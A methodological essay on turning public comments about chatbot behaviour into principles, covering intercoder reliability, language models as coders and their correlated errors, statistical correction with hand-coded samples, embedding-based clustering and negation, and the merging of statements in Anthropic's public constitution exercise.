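A comment such as "be honest" is like an easy job title in that coders will almost always agree on it, although it leaves open whether the writer meant admitting uncertainty, giving blunt feedback or not inventing facts. The comment about the father's pills is far more informative, but coders are more likely to disagree about it. Better-educated respondents tend to write longer answers, so coders may well agree less on those, and a single reliability figure for the whole sample may not hold for every group.

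Coders also explained their thinking aloud on 100 of the descriptions. They relied on informal rules based on superficial features of the text. Conrad and colleagues think such rules probably help coders agree without necessarily making their codes correct.

### Rare values

The most useful comments in a public consultation are often rare. A developer hardly needs a survey to learn that nearly everyone wants a chatbot to be honest, but a request that only 3% of people make may be something nobody at the company has considered. Overall agreement between coders tends to be least informative about rare categories, because they contribute so little to it. Ana and Ben, for example, agreed 94% of the time but matched on only half of their yes decisions.

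Suppose that 30 of 1,000 responses ask for fewer warnings, and that a coder is right 95% of the time, both on responses that ask for this and on those that don't. The coder would find about 28 or 29 of the 30, but would also wrongly include 5% of the other 970, or about 48. The reported share would be 7.7% instead of 3%, and more than 60% of the comments in the category wouldn't belong there. Two coders this accurate, making independent mistakes, would agree about 90% of the time, which is about the level the student coders had reached by the end of their training.

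In practice, coders don't make mistakes so evenly. Few would file a request for more jokes under warnings, and a coder who is tired or unfamiliar with the idea may miss most of the 30. The error can go in either direction, and readers can't tell which from the agreement figure.

Random coding errors need not cancel out. *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability* (Grimmer, King and Superti, 2015) gives a two-category example in which 70% of documents belong to the first category. One coder is right 80% of the time and the other 90%, and averaging their results puts the first category's share at 64%. Because the larger category has more documents to misclassify, more are wrongly moved out of it than into it, so its share is underestimated and the smaller category's is overestimated. The design effect doesn't capture this bias because it measures how much an estimate varies from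 coder to coder, not whether it is centered on the truth.

The choice of reliability measure also matters more for rare categories. Suppose Ana and Ben each code 250 responses and rho is 0.02. The design effect is only 1.3 if K is their percent agreement, 0.94, but 3.6 if K is their kappa, 0.47. Sturgis prefers percent agreement, partly because chance agreement is low when a codebook has many categories. That argument is reasonable for a codebook as a whole, but kappa is safer for a single yes-or-no question where nearly every answer is no, because chance agreement is then high.

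For a category with 30 responses, the most practical check is often to read all of them and everything under "other", which a team can do in an afternoon. The team can also have two people search the full set of responses for the rare idea and combine what they find. This makes them less likely to miss a relevant comment, and false matches are easy to discard later. The resulting counts aren't comparable with those for other categories, but the purpose of the search is to make sure the idea reaches the next step.

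### Reliable coding can still be wrong

Suppose the codebook tells coders to file every comment that mentions medicine under "medical caution". Any two people could apply this rule with almost perfect agreement, but both would put the comment about the father's pills in a category that means nearly the opposite of what its author wanted.

In the conference talk *Coding Verbal Data*, Krippendorff said, "A code can be very reliable but wrong." Krippendorff uses the term semantic validity for how well the codes match the way ordinary readers, or preferably the respondents themselves, would categorize the responses. Content analysts have sometimes shown their codes to the people who wrote the texts, and very often found that the codes had nothing to do with what the writers meant. Survey researchers can check this more easily because they can go back to some of their respondents and ask.

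Agreement between coders limits their average accuracy. When two coders disagree about a response, at least one of them is wrong, so Grimmer and colleagues show that the average accuracy of two coders can be no higher than (1 + agreement) / 2. With 94% agreement, it is at most 97%. Agreement doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy, because two coders can make the same mistakes. Grimmer and colleagues object to the common practice of training coders until they pass a threshold, usually 70% to 80%, and then ignoring the remaining errors. They recommend reporting the final result as a range that reflects this uncertainty. For a constitution, this could mean checking whether a principle would still have been selected at the low end of its range.

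The best-known example of a coding rule that misrepresented the public comes from ANES. For about two decades, it asked open-ended questions about politics and scored the answers as right or wrong, and political scientists used the scores as evidence of how much Americans knew. One question was what job William Rehnquist, who headed the US Supreme Court, held. In an abstract from the ANES conference, the political scientist James Gibson reported that people got no credit for saying Rehnquist was a justice on the Supreme Court. They had to say Chief Justice of the US Supreme Court, which Gibson noted was technically not the correct title. In 2000, only about one respondent in ten met the standard, though perhaps another quarter came close.

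DeBell (2013), in *Harder Than It Looks*, concluded that the old scoring procedures were neither reliable nor replicable and had not been shown to be optimally valid, which cast doubt on conclusions about the public's competence that relied on them. DeBell's replacement used specific written rules with a stated reason for each code, gave credit for partly correct answers, and had several coders work independently. The resulting scores were extremely reliable, and software could reproduce them almost exactly. Better agreement alone would not have fixed the validity problem, because coders could have applied the strict rule about the title perfectly and still made the public look just as ignorant.

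A question about Rehnquist at least has a right answer that the researcher knows. In another talk at the conference, the sociologist Carl Roberts pointed out that when a survey asks for opinions, the respondent is the expert instead. The same is true of comments about how a chatbot should behave. If a coder and a comment's author disagree about what the comment means, the author is presumably right, so checking interpretations with the authors is more valuable than another round of coder training.

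### Whether coders should agree at all

Some qualitative researchers reject measuring agreement between coders. They see coding as interpretation, and think that what a reader notices depends on their background and experience. A nurse and a software engineer may see different things in the comment about the pills, and both may be right. If a project requires them to agree, they will settle on whatever is easiest to agree on, such as the presence of the word "medicine". Many other qualitative researchers have team members code separately and then compare, but they treat disagreements as something to learn from and don't try to eliminate them.

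This objection has some merit, since the informal rules that Conrad and colleagues observed are the kind of shortcut it predicts. Jim Potter, a communication researcher who also spoke at the ANES conference, argued that coders sometimes have to infer what a respondent meant, and that researchers are wrong to treat all such inference as a threat to validity. For example, a coder who takes the sarcastic comment "great, another disclaimer" literally will record it as praise.

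A developer who turns comments into rules is making a factual claim about other people. If a company says that the public asked for fewer warnings, someone else should be able to read the same comments and find the same request. Krippendorff argues that the coding instructions have to be replicable. If other coders can't reproduce the results from the instructions alone, the researchers can't assure anyone that the results describe the respondents rather than the coders. For the same reason, Krippendorff does not think comparing two coders from one research team is enough, since they may share assumptions that aren't written in the codebook.

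The reply seems right for counting comments but much weaker for deciding which categories to count. While analysts are still working out the categories, they benefit from readers with different backgrounds who notice different things, and a high agreement score may only mean that the readers think alike. Agreement becomes necessary, though never sufficient, once the number of comments in a category affects which principles a model learns.

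Some disagreements between coders will remain because the comment itself is ambiguous. ANES has its coders discuss each disagreement until they settle on one code. This makes it easier to produce a table, but the final code doesn't show that two careful readers understood the comment differently. A project can keep both original codes alongside the final one and rerun its counts under either reading. If there are enough ambiguous comments to change which principles go forward, it can ask the commenters what they meant.

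## Coding answers with language models

A language model can code a thousand short comments in minutes for a dollar or two, so it is an attractive replacement for a team of human coders. The best models now match or beat trained assistants on some coding tasks, but using one model to code every comment introduces an error that is harder to notice than disagreement between human coders.

### Applying a codebook and inventing one

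In deductive coding, the analyst supplies the codebook and the model assigns each response to its categories. In inductive coding, the codes are drawn from the responses themselves, as Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues explain in *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025). Inductive coding carries an extra risk because the model might never create a category for a complaint. It might label the comment about the father's pills and others like it "medical safety", and the list of themes would then not show that anyone had complained about warnings. In deductive coding, the model might misfile the comment, but the codebook would still contain the category "fewer warnings". In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026), GPT-5.4 came fairly close to human coders on inductive coding, though most accuracy studies test deductive coding.

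For either task, the analyst picks a model and writes the prompt, which can include definitions of the categories and examples of answers people have already coded. The analyst also decides how many answers to send at once and how many times to run the task, since many models give slightly different output each time. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero removes most of this variation, where the provider allows it.

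*Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) compares eight set-ups. Results differed most clearly between prompts with and without coding instructions, while step-by-step reasoning and combining repeated runs mattered less. Researchers who use a model therefore still need to write a good codebook.

### Accuracy with a given codebook

*AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with human coders on answers from a German panel survey that asks its members why they take part. Two researchers had coded 5,072 of the answers into 22 categories with a kappa of 0.91, which made their coding an unusually firm benchmark. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo, then coded the same answers. The prompt contained the category names alone, the names with definitions, or the names with one example each.

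The models were scored by macro F1. For a single category, F1 combines the share of the model's assignments that were right with the share of the true cases it found. Macro F1 averages this over all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. GPT-4o scored about 0.7 with every prompt. The two open models did worse, although adding examples to the bare category names raised both scores by 0.18.

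All three models did very badly on the catch-all categories, with F1 between 0.02 and 0.3. They put far fewer answers under "other" than the researchers had. Mistral NeMo also assigned too many answers to several named categories, such as wanting to give an opinion. Underusing "other" would be a serious fault in a consultation about AI, because an analyst would look there for ideas that the codebook missed.

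Fine-tuning GPT-4o, or training it further on coded answers, raised its score to 0.87 and brought its category shares into line with the human ones. But von der Heyde and colleagues used 4,048 coded answers, about four times the number of statements Anthropic's participants submitted, and a developer who had already coded that many comments by hand would have few left for the model to code.

Newer models need much less help. Hudde and Taflinger (2026), in *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*, asked 1,419 Americans aged 20 to 33 why they would or wouldn't date a supporter of the other political party. They developed 15 codes and agreed on how to code every answer. Two student assistants and eight models then coded answers using the same instructions. The students' agreement with the researchers' coding, measured by kappa, was 0.65 and 0.66. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.72 and Claude Sonnet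 4.5 0.71, and GPT-5.2 also did significantly better than the students. The smallest models, GPT-5 nano and Mistral Small 4, did worse.

Adding 200 coded answers to the prompt improved every model except GPT-5 nano, mainly on the codes they had applied least accurately. Batch size mostly affected cost. Coding everything with Sonnet cost about $7 when Hudde and Taflinger sent one answer at a time and about $1 in batches of ten. Batches of 50 sometimes came back with only 47 answers coded. In a public consultation, this would lose three comments that nobody had decided to reject, so analysts should at least check that the counts match.

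Accuracy in this study means agreement with the two researchers who wrote the codebook. The models disagreed with them more often on the 44% of answers where at least one student also had. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which repeats coding tasks from 14 political science studies, also finds that models agree with people more on tasks where people agree with each other. Results therefore vary a lot with the material. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), the best models matched an expert standard 87% to 93% of the time, while *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) reports that models had difficulty coding ethnographic texts.

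### When the human codes are also in doubt

Nearly all of these studies treat human codes as correct. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. Three trained people and five models applied a codebook of 72 codes, assigning any number of codes to each message. The study measured agreement between two coders with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of codes both assigned to a message divided by the number that either assigned. It averaged 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model.

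The models did poorly by the usual standard, but an education researcher also compared pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. In the 515 human-model comparisons with a clear preference, the researcher chose the human set 51.5% of the time, not significantly different from half. The choice of model mattered more. The researcher preferred Claude Opus 4.8's codes in 59% of its comparisons with people, GPT-4o's in 40% and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 37%.

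The results also varied widely between codes. When only the humans or only the models had used the code for adapting a task to pupils' levels, the expert endorsed 86% of the human uses and 27% of the models'. For a code about inquiry and deep questions, the expert endorsed 23% of the human uses and 65% of the models'. The counts per code are small, and Liu and colleagues note that another expert might have sided with the human coders. Still, the results support choosing between people and models separately for each code. In comments about chatbots, a model can probably code explicit requests for shorter answers, but complaints that depend on sarcasm or an unstated purpose may need a person.

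### Four models and 1,260 public comments

Comments on government regulations are closer to public input on AI, because people write at any length and often make several arguments at once. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models code 1,260 comments on a US Department of Agriculture rule about what shops must stock if they accept SNAP, the federal food benefit. Each model recorded whether a comment supported or opposed the rule and named its main argument in one or two words. The researchers ran each model once with each of five prompt wordings and checked the stances against 150 hand-coded comments. In a second task, the models chose the main argument from an expert codebook.

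| Model | Stance agreement, open task | Themes: average (range) | Theme agreement, expert codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.5% | 232 (204–274) | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.7% | 237 (196–288) | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.3% | 162 (122–190) | 55% |
| Mistral Medium | 95.6% | 137 (122–145) | 41% |

A team that chose its model by stance agreement would have picked Mistral Medium, which produced the fewest themes and matched the hand-coded themes least often. A model's ability to tell support from opposition is weak evidence of how it will sort the reasons people give.

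Changing the model altered the themes more than changing the prompt did. When the same model was given two different prompts, its lists of theme labels had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.13, compared with 0.03 for lists from different models. If each list had 200 labels, two lists would share about 46 labels in the first case and 12 in the second.

Part of this gap comes from vocabulary, because the measure counts "healthy access" and "healthy food access" as different themes. Najera and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the models still differed after software grouped labels by meaning, though they describe the grouping as only a partial control. The prompt matters too. GPT-5.4 produced between 196 and 288 themes depending on the prompt's wording, but each wording was run only once, so some of that range may be chance.

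The researchers then took each model's most frequent theme for each comment and sorted the comments into four types.

| Type | Definition | Open task | Expert codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All four models give one theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Binary theme split | The models give two themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Deep theme disagreement | The models give three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
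| Stance disagreement | The models differ on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The 78% figure probably overstates how much the models differed in substance. Najera and colleagues present one comment as a deep disagreement, but under one prompt it received the labels "Reduced Access", "Access Loss", "Access Concerns" and "Food Access", and all four models recorded it as opposed to the rule. The comments also include 475 near-copies of nine form letters. Copies of each letter make up about 4% of all comments on average, so how the models labeled a few letters could shift these percentages noticeably.

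Nutrition researchers had earlier developed the expert codebook's 17 categories from a sample of the comments. The codebook greatly reduced deep disagreement, but Najera and colleagues argue that it suppressed the disagreement without resolving it. That seems partly right, because the models could choose only one category. If a shop owner wrote about both cost and spoiled food, one of those arguments would go uncoded. But some of the reduction came from replacing synonyms with a common term, which is what a codebook is for. This codebook also had separate categories for nutrition, health and the relationship between them, and human coders might well have disagreed about those too.

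In the last part of the study, the four models and one human annotator independently labeled 40 comments, ten of each type. They then saw other labels and could revise their own. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each changed nine labels, always to an idea already in the first round. Mistral and Llama each changed 17, and the annotator changed 21, nine of them to a new idea.

For example, a trainee dietitian wrote in support of the rule because many families can't afford healthy food. The annotator first labeled the comment as about the health of less affluent people. Because of a quotation one of the models had picked out, the annotator decided this was too narrow and changed the label to refer to the health of the whole population, which no model had mentioned. On another comment, seeing the other labels increased the number of distinct themes from two to four.

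The comparison isn't quite even, since the annotator had labels from both of the models' rounds, with supporting quotations, while each model had only the four first-round labels. The counts also don't show whether the revisions were improvements, but they suggest that a person who reads alongside several models can find meanings that none of the models produced.

Najera and colleagues base an audit procedure, the Interpretive Audit Pipeline, on these results. It keeps every model's label instead of merging them, sorts comments by type of disagreement, and assigns people to read the disputed ones. This is a sensible use of limited reading time, but if all four models misread a comment in the same way, it counts as consensus and nobody is assigned to read it.

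### One model is one coder

A model that codes every comment is a single coder with the whole workload, which is the worst case for the coder design effect. Collecting more comments doesn't correct its consistent mistakes. Suppose 9% of people want fewer warnings, but the estimate is 12% because the model also counts some complaints about long answers. With 10,000 comments, the estimate is 3 percentage points too high even though the usual margin of error is only 0.6 points.

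Repeating the run won't reveal this kind of error. In the German study, Mistral NeMo gave identical codes on two runs but was much less accurate than GPT-4o. If a model codes requests for fewer warnings as requests for caution, it will probably do the same on the next run.

Adding a second model provides limited help because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right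 on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

These tests have answer keys, unlike public comments, but there is some evidence from coding too. Even when all five models in the study by Liu and colleagues assigned a code, human coders had assigned it only 63% of the time. *Coding Text Answers to Open-ended Questions* (He and Schonlau, 2021) studied older statistical classifiers and concluded that a second automated coder would be redundant. The pattern did not hold in the ethnographic study, where the models agreed with each other less than the human coders did.

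Shared errors can raise the agreement between two models while making the codes they agree on less reliable. Suppose two models each miscode 10% of comments on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of comments, and about 1% of those agreed codes are wrong. If half of each model's errors are on comments the other also miscodes, they agree on 90%, and nearly 6% of the agreed codes are wrong.

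### How coding choices change conclusions

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's errors change a researcher's conclusions. They repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 comparisons between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. A conclusion counted as wrong if the models' labels and the human labels disagreed on whether a difference was statistically significant, or on its direction.

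Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and those from the smallest models about 50%, close to the 53% for random labels. Researchers could also often change the conclusion by choosing a different model or prompt. Where the human labels showed no difference between groups, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94% of cases. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination reversed its direction in 68% of cases.

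The newest models in the study were of GPT-4o's generation, so current ones would presumably do better. The test is also strict, because a small change in a borderline result can count as a wrong conclusion, and errors were most common near the threshold for significance. Hudde and Taflinger's results were more reassuring. They used the coded answers to predict how people reacted to dating profiles in an experiment, and the estimates were almost identical whether the researchers, the students or the models had done the coding. But the difference between people willing and unwilling to date across party lines was large, so coding errors were less likely to hide it.

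A theme that barely reaches the level of support needed to become a principle is at risk in the same way as a borderline statistical result. Comparisons between countries are also at risk if a model recognizes a request better in one language than in another. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried. This limits selective reporting, but it doesn't correct the bias of the chosen model.

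### Correcting the estimate with a hand-coded sample

Analysts can estimate the bias in a language model's coding by having people code a random sample of the comments without seeing the model's codes. For example, if the model marks 1,200 of 10,000 comments, or 12%, as asking for fewer warnings, people could code 500 of the 10,000 to check that share.

| | People: yes | People: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
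| Model: yes | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| Model: no | 10 | 425 | 435 |
| Total | 50 | 450 | 500 |

Each sampled comment stands for 20 in the full set. The 25 false matches therefore suggest about 500 false matches overall, and the ten missed comments suggest about 200 missed. The corrected count is 1,200 − 500 + 200 = 900, or 9%. In terms of shares:

corrected share = model's share of all comments + (people's share of sample − model's share of sample) = 12% + (10% − 13%) = 9%

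The model marked 13% of the sample but only 12% of all comments, so the sample probably contains slightly too many comments of this kind. The correction adjusts for this, whereas reporting the 10% that people found in the sample would not. It also reduces the margin of error from about 2.6 percentage points to 2.3, because the differences between the two sets of codes vary less than the codes themselves. Getting the same reduction without the model would require coding about 145 more comments by hand. If people and the model had disagreed on only ten of the 500 comments in the sample, the margin would have been about 1.3 points. The uncorrected estimate of 12% has a margin of only 0.6 points, so its range wrongly excludes 9%.

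Design-based supervised learning applies the same idea to regressions and to samples in which some comments are more likely to be chosen than others. It replaces each comment's code with:

model's code + (people's code − model's code) / probability of selection

The second term applies only to comments that people coded. Baumann and colleagues explain that the method works no matter how biased the model is, as long as the analysts know each comment's probability of selection and that probability is never zero or close to it. Prediction-powered inference uses essentially the same correction for an average.

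This lets analysts combine the correction with the audit procedure of Najera and colleagues. They could hand-code 20% of the comments on which models disagree and 2% of the rest. Each difference between a hand code and the model's code would then count five times in the first group and 50 times in the second. If people read only the disputed comments, errors that all the models share would stay in the estimate.

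In tests by Baumann and colleagues, the correction reduced false findings of a difference to the expected rate but raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human codes alone, the false-positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when human and model codes were combined without correction. For a project the size of Anthropic's, with 1,127 statements, coding everything by hand may be simpler. Hudde and Taflinger think the gains from using a model may be fairly small below about 1,000 responses.

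The method also treats the human codes as correct, so several people should code the sample. Some comments will have no single right code, and for these *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes reporting a range that allows for the ambiguity. Rare requests are also a problem because a random sample of 500 comments would contain only about 15 from a category that makes up 3% of the total.

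Finally, the correction fixes the count but not the coding of individual comments. In the example, analysts would know that the model had missed about 200 requests for fewer warnings but would have found only ten of them. If one of the others contained an idea that nobody else had raised, that idea would still be missing when the analysts began to group and merge the comments.

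## Grouping similar statements and merging duplicates

After coding, analysts shorten the list of comments by grouping similar ones and merging apparent duplicates. Merging is riskier because, unlike grouping, it replaces the original comments with a single sentence. For example, "Tell me when you aren't sure" and "Don't lie" both belong in a group on honesty, but merging them would probably lose some of the meaning of one of them.

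### How software groups texts

BERTopic is a widely used tool for grouping texts. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about data centers, describes its four steps. First, an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers. A second program shortens each list, to five numbers in this study, to make clusters easier to find. A clustering program then finds areas where many texts lie close together. The last step picks out the words most typical of each cluster, and a person or a language model then writes a description.

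Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), an older kind of topic model, works from word counts instead. It represents a topic as a set of words that tend to occur together and each text as a mixture of topics.

An embedding usually represents a whole comment as a single list of numbers, however many points the comment makes. The comment about the father's pills would lie between comments about candor and comments about warnings, or close to other comments about medicine. Splitting comments into separate points before embedding them avoids this. For *DOCKET*, a dataset of comments on US regulations, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) used a language model to break comments into single claims. One letter from the American Civil Liberties Union yielded five claims.

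Analysts also choose several settings, and each can change the groups.

The embedding model determines which differences between texts affect the grouping. A model trained mostly on news may represent "disclaimer" and "warning" as less similar than a chatbot user would consider them.

In k-means, the analyst chooses the number of groups, and the method places that many centers among the texts and assigns each text to the nearest one. Analysts often choose the number with the elbow method, adding groups until another one no longer makes the existing groups much tighter. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) tested seven numbers of groups, from 2 to 10, in a study of employment patterns. The best text-based method changed with the number of groups, but text-based groupings still did better overall than those made without text. A developer could hope for the same pattern in public input,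 where changing the number of groups changes the list of specific requests but not a broad finding such as "people want honesty."

Other methods group texts whose similarity exceeds a threshold. A strict threshold leaves many near-duplicates in separate groups, while a loose one combines different requests. Some of these methods also form chains. If "be honest about what you don't know" is close to "be careful with medical facts", and that is close to "add a medical warning", all three may end up in one group although the first and last have little in common.

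Methods also differ in how they treat unusual comments. K-means assigns every text to a cluster, so a lone request for jokes might be grouped with requests for politeness. BERTopic's usual clustering program leaves such texts unassigned, sometimes in large numbers. *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (Compton, 2025) analyzed 1,140 BERTopic runs with varying settings. On the larger of two collections, the number of sentences without a topic ranged from about 42,000 to 62,000. Someone should read the unassigned comments, just as someone should read everything under "other" in a codebook.

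Many clustering programs start from a random position, so they can give different groups on each run. Analysts can fix the starting point, as *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics to a Human, a Robot* (2025) did for its k-means clusters. This lets others reproduce the result, but it doesn't show whether another starting point would have given the same groups.

### Why opposite views land together

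Consider three comments:

- A: "The AI should warn users about medical advice."
- B: "The AI should not warn users about medical advice."
- C: "Stop telling me to ask my doctor."

B and C want nearly the same thing, and A wants the opposite. Software usually compares texts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. In the simplest case the lists are word counts. A has eight different words and B has the same eight plus "not", so their similarity is:

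8 / √(8 × 9) = 0.94

B and C share no words, so their similarity is 0. A program using these figures would group B with its opposite and leave out C.

Modern embeddings would represent B and C as related, but they still tend to place A and B close together. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual definition of similarity in this field is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of two long sentences about grants that differ by only two words. Their similarity was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 when one sentence was negated.

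Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, measured the problem by using embedding models to search for arguments on one side of a claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the strongest of the three models they tested, 39.7% of the results were on the right topic but the wrong side, even though the search instructions stated which side to look for. Ordinary clustering includes no such instruction, so there is little reason to expect it to do better. Further training on pairs of opposing arguments cut these errors to 2%, but on another test set it raised the share of results with the right stance but the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%.

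For public comments, the simplest remedy is to sort by stance before grouping. *Revealing Fine-Grained Values and Opinions in Large Language Models* (2024) did this by clustering texts that supported a set of propositions separately from texts that opposed them. This works well when everyone is responding to the same proposition. Comments on how a chatbot should behave cover many subjects, so analysts would have to find the subjects before splitting each one by stance. *Proposing Topic Models and Evaluation Frameworks for Analyzing Associations with External Outcomes* (2026) takes this approach by prompting a language model to determine whether a finished group contains opposing views and how to divide it.

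A group that mixes opposing views is most misleading when analysts treat its size as a measure of support. If 30 people want more medical warnings and 30 want fewer, a group of 60 labeled "medical warnings" looks like strong demand for more warnings.

### Comparing two groupings

Two analysts, or two runs of the same program, may use different labels and different numbers of groups, so percent agreement on labels doesn't make sense. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) instead measures how much two groupings agree on which pairs of comments belong together, after allowing for chance. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score about 0.

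Suppose Ana sorts six comments into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, while Ben puts comment 3 in the second group. There are 15 possible pairs. Ana puts six of them together, Ben seven, and four pairs are together in both groupings. By chance, they would have 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs in common. The index divides the excess over chance by the largest excess possible, using the average of six and seven as the maximum:

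ARI = (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32

A disagreement about one comment has a large effect here because there are few comments. The index also falls when people sort at different levels of detail. If Ana divides 12 comments into four groups of three, and Ben joins Ana's groups in pairs to make two groups of six, the ARI is only 0.42, even if they agree completely about what the comments mean.

*TriTopic* (2026) reports that standard topic models often reach an ARI of only about 0.72 between runs that differ only in their random start. Stability varies with the material, though. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, all ten runs on posts opposed to data centers produced the same four stable clusters. The software grouped a language model's explanations of each post's stance instead of the messier posts themselves. The cleaner text probably helped, but any misreading by the language model would have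 carried over into every run.

Stable groupings, like reliable codes, can still be wrong. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) generated texts from known topics and ran LDA 50 times on each collection. The topics from different runs generally resembled one another more than they resembled the true topics. Nobody knows the true topics in real comments, so analysts can measure only repeatability.

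#### People and GPT-5.4 on 903 answers

*LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* used the ARI to compare people with GPT-5.4 on 903 answers to six questions from a survey of European PhD students. Both created their own codes and then grouped them into broader themes. The average ARI between person and model was 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for themes.

| Question | Answers | ARI, codes | ARI, themes |
|---|---|---|---|
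| How to make doctoral education more accessible | 266 | 0.44 | Not available |
| How to improve students' finances | 199 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| One thing that would improve well-being | 173 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Barriers to mobility or recognition | 146 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Personal experience | 64 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Anything else | 55 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The scores run from 0.31 to 0.85, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular question. The two questions with the most answers had the lowest scores for codes, and weighting by the number of answers lowers the average for codes from 0.61 to 0.56. Both questions ask for proposals without limiting how many a person can make. A question about what rules a chatbot should follow is similar, so a developer can probably expect scores nearer the bottom of the range.

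The study also gives a figure of 0.68 for humans, and concludes that the differences between people and the model are comparable to typical human consistency. But the 0.68 compares each coder's codes with that same coder's themes. Since the themes are built from the codes, some resemblance is almost guaranteed. Only one person coded each question, so the study can't show how closely two people would have agreed, or whether a result reflects a hard question or an unusual coder.

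When the coders reviewed the model's results afterward, they all said that the results reflected their own categories and that they would support using the method on more data. This included the person who coded the question on finances, where the ARI was 0.35. It is evidently much easier for a grouping to look reasonable to people than to match the one they made themselves.

### The merging table in the Anthropic exercise

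The Anthropic exercise merged statements by hand. Three people worked independently and settled their differences by consensus. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the three disagreed, but they do publish a table of the statements they considered duplicates and what became of them. One row has an error that hides its sources. In the other 15 rows, 69 statements became 33. These are the largest rows, along with the one on disability:

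| Subject | Statements before | Statements after |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, factuality and honesty | 13 | 8 |
| Objectivity and lack of bias | 10 | 4 |
| Humans' place above AI | 9 | 5 |
| Avoiding harm | 6 | 3 |
| Benefiting humans | 6 | 2 |
| Accessibility for people with disabilities | 3 | 1 |

Many of the merges are hard to fault. For example, "The AI should be fair" adds nothing to "The AI must be fair and impartial". The team also split one statement that covered both being objective and encouraging people to consult other sources, and used each half in a different place.

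Other merges lost part of what people had asked for:

| Part of the submitted statement | Merged version | What was lost |
|---|---|---|
| "provide facts, and all possible solutions to questions" | Only provide facts and answer as accurately as possible | The request for all possible solutions |
| "present a warning perhaps to always do outside research" | Encourage the user to look to other sources | The warning |
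| "show concern for all but not try to inject its opinion" | Stick with facts over opinion | Concern for all |
| "only be used as a tool for good" | Be oriented towards the good and contribute to the good of humans | A limit on how people use AI |

The first is the most serious. Someone who asks for all possible solutions wants a fuller answer, and the word "only" in the merged version pushes toward a narrower one. The third still makes a clear enough request but loses the wish for a considerate tone.

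Merging can also broaden a request. One person wanted the AI to show all sides of political disagreements, and another wanted it to show both sides of the political spectrum. The team combined these with a more general statement, and under the merged version, the AI should give information that reflects "all sides of a situation". A person might well want balance on tax policy but not on whether vaccines work.

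The error is in the row on diversity. The merged statement is that the AI should accept people of different races, ages, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds, with a note that it combines three statements. But the row lists only two, both about asking the user for clarification, and the same two appear in the next row, where they belong. This looks like a copying mistake and probably had no effect on the constitution. Still, a reader can't use this table to trace principle 55 back to the public and would have to search the released data. Checking that each merged statement shares some content with each of its listed sources would have caught the error.

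*C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, collected 495 items from several sources, then left out the public constitution because researchers had created it by modifying what participants wrote. It kept the 20 participants' original statements with the most agreement and the 20 with the most disagreement.

### Merging after the vote

Participants in the Anthropic exercise voted on the original statements, and the researchers merged them afterward. Nobody voted on the merged wording.

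A merged principle may have less support than the statements it combines. If 80% of people agree with each of two statements, the share who agree with both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how much the two groups of dissenters overlap. With three such statements, it could be as low as 40%. For near-duplicates, the overlap is probably large and the loss of support small. The loss matters more when a merge joins different ideas, as in the principle that combines being easy to understand with being concise, since some people find short answers harder to follow.

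An organizer can instead merge duplicates before people vote. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes a process in which people talk to a chatbot that turns what they care about into a "values card". Software looks for similar cards among those already accepted, and a language model checks whether any of them expresses the same value. If none does, the new card is accepted. People vote only on accepted cards, so every vote concerns the exact wording used in later steps.

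When the model finds a match, it replaces the participant's wording with someone else's, and a wrong match removes an idea before anyone can vote for it. Early participants also have an advantage, because the model matches later cards to their wording. Merging after the vote at least leaves a record of how people responded to each original statement.

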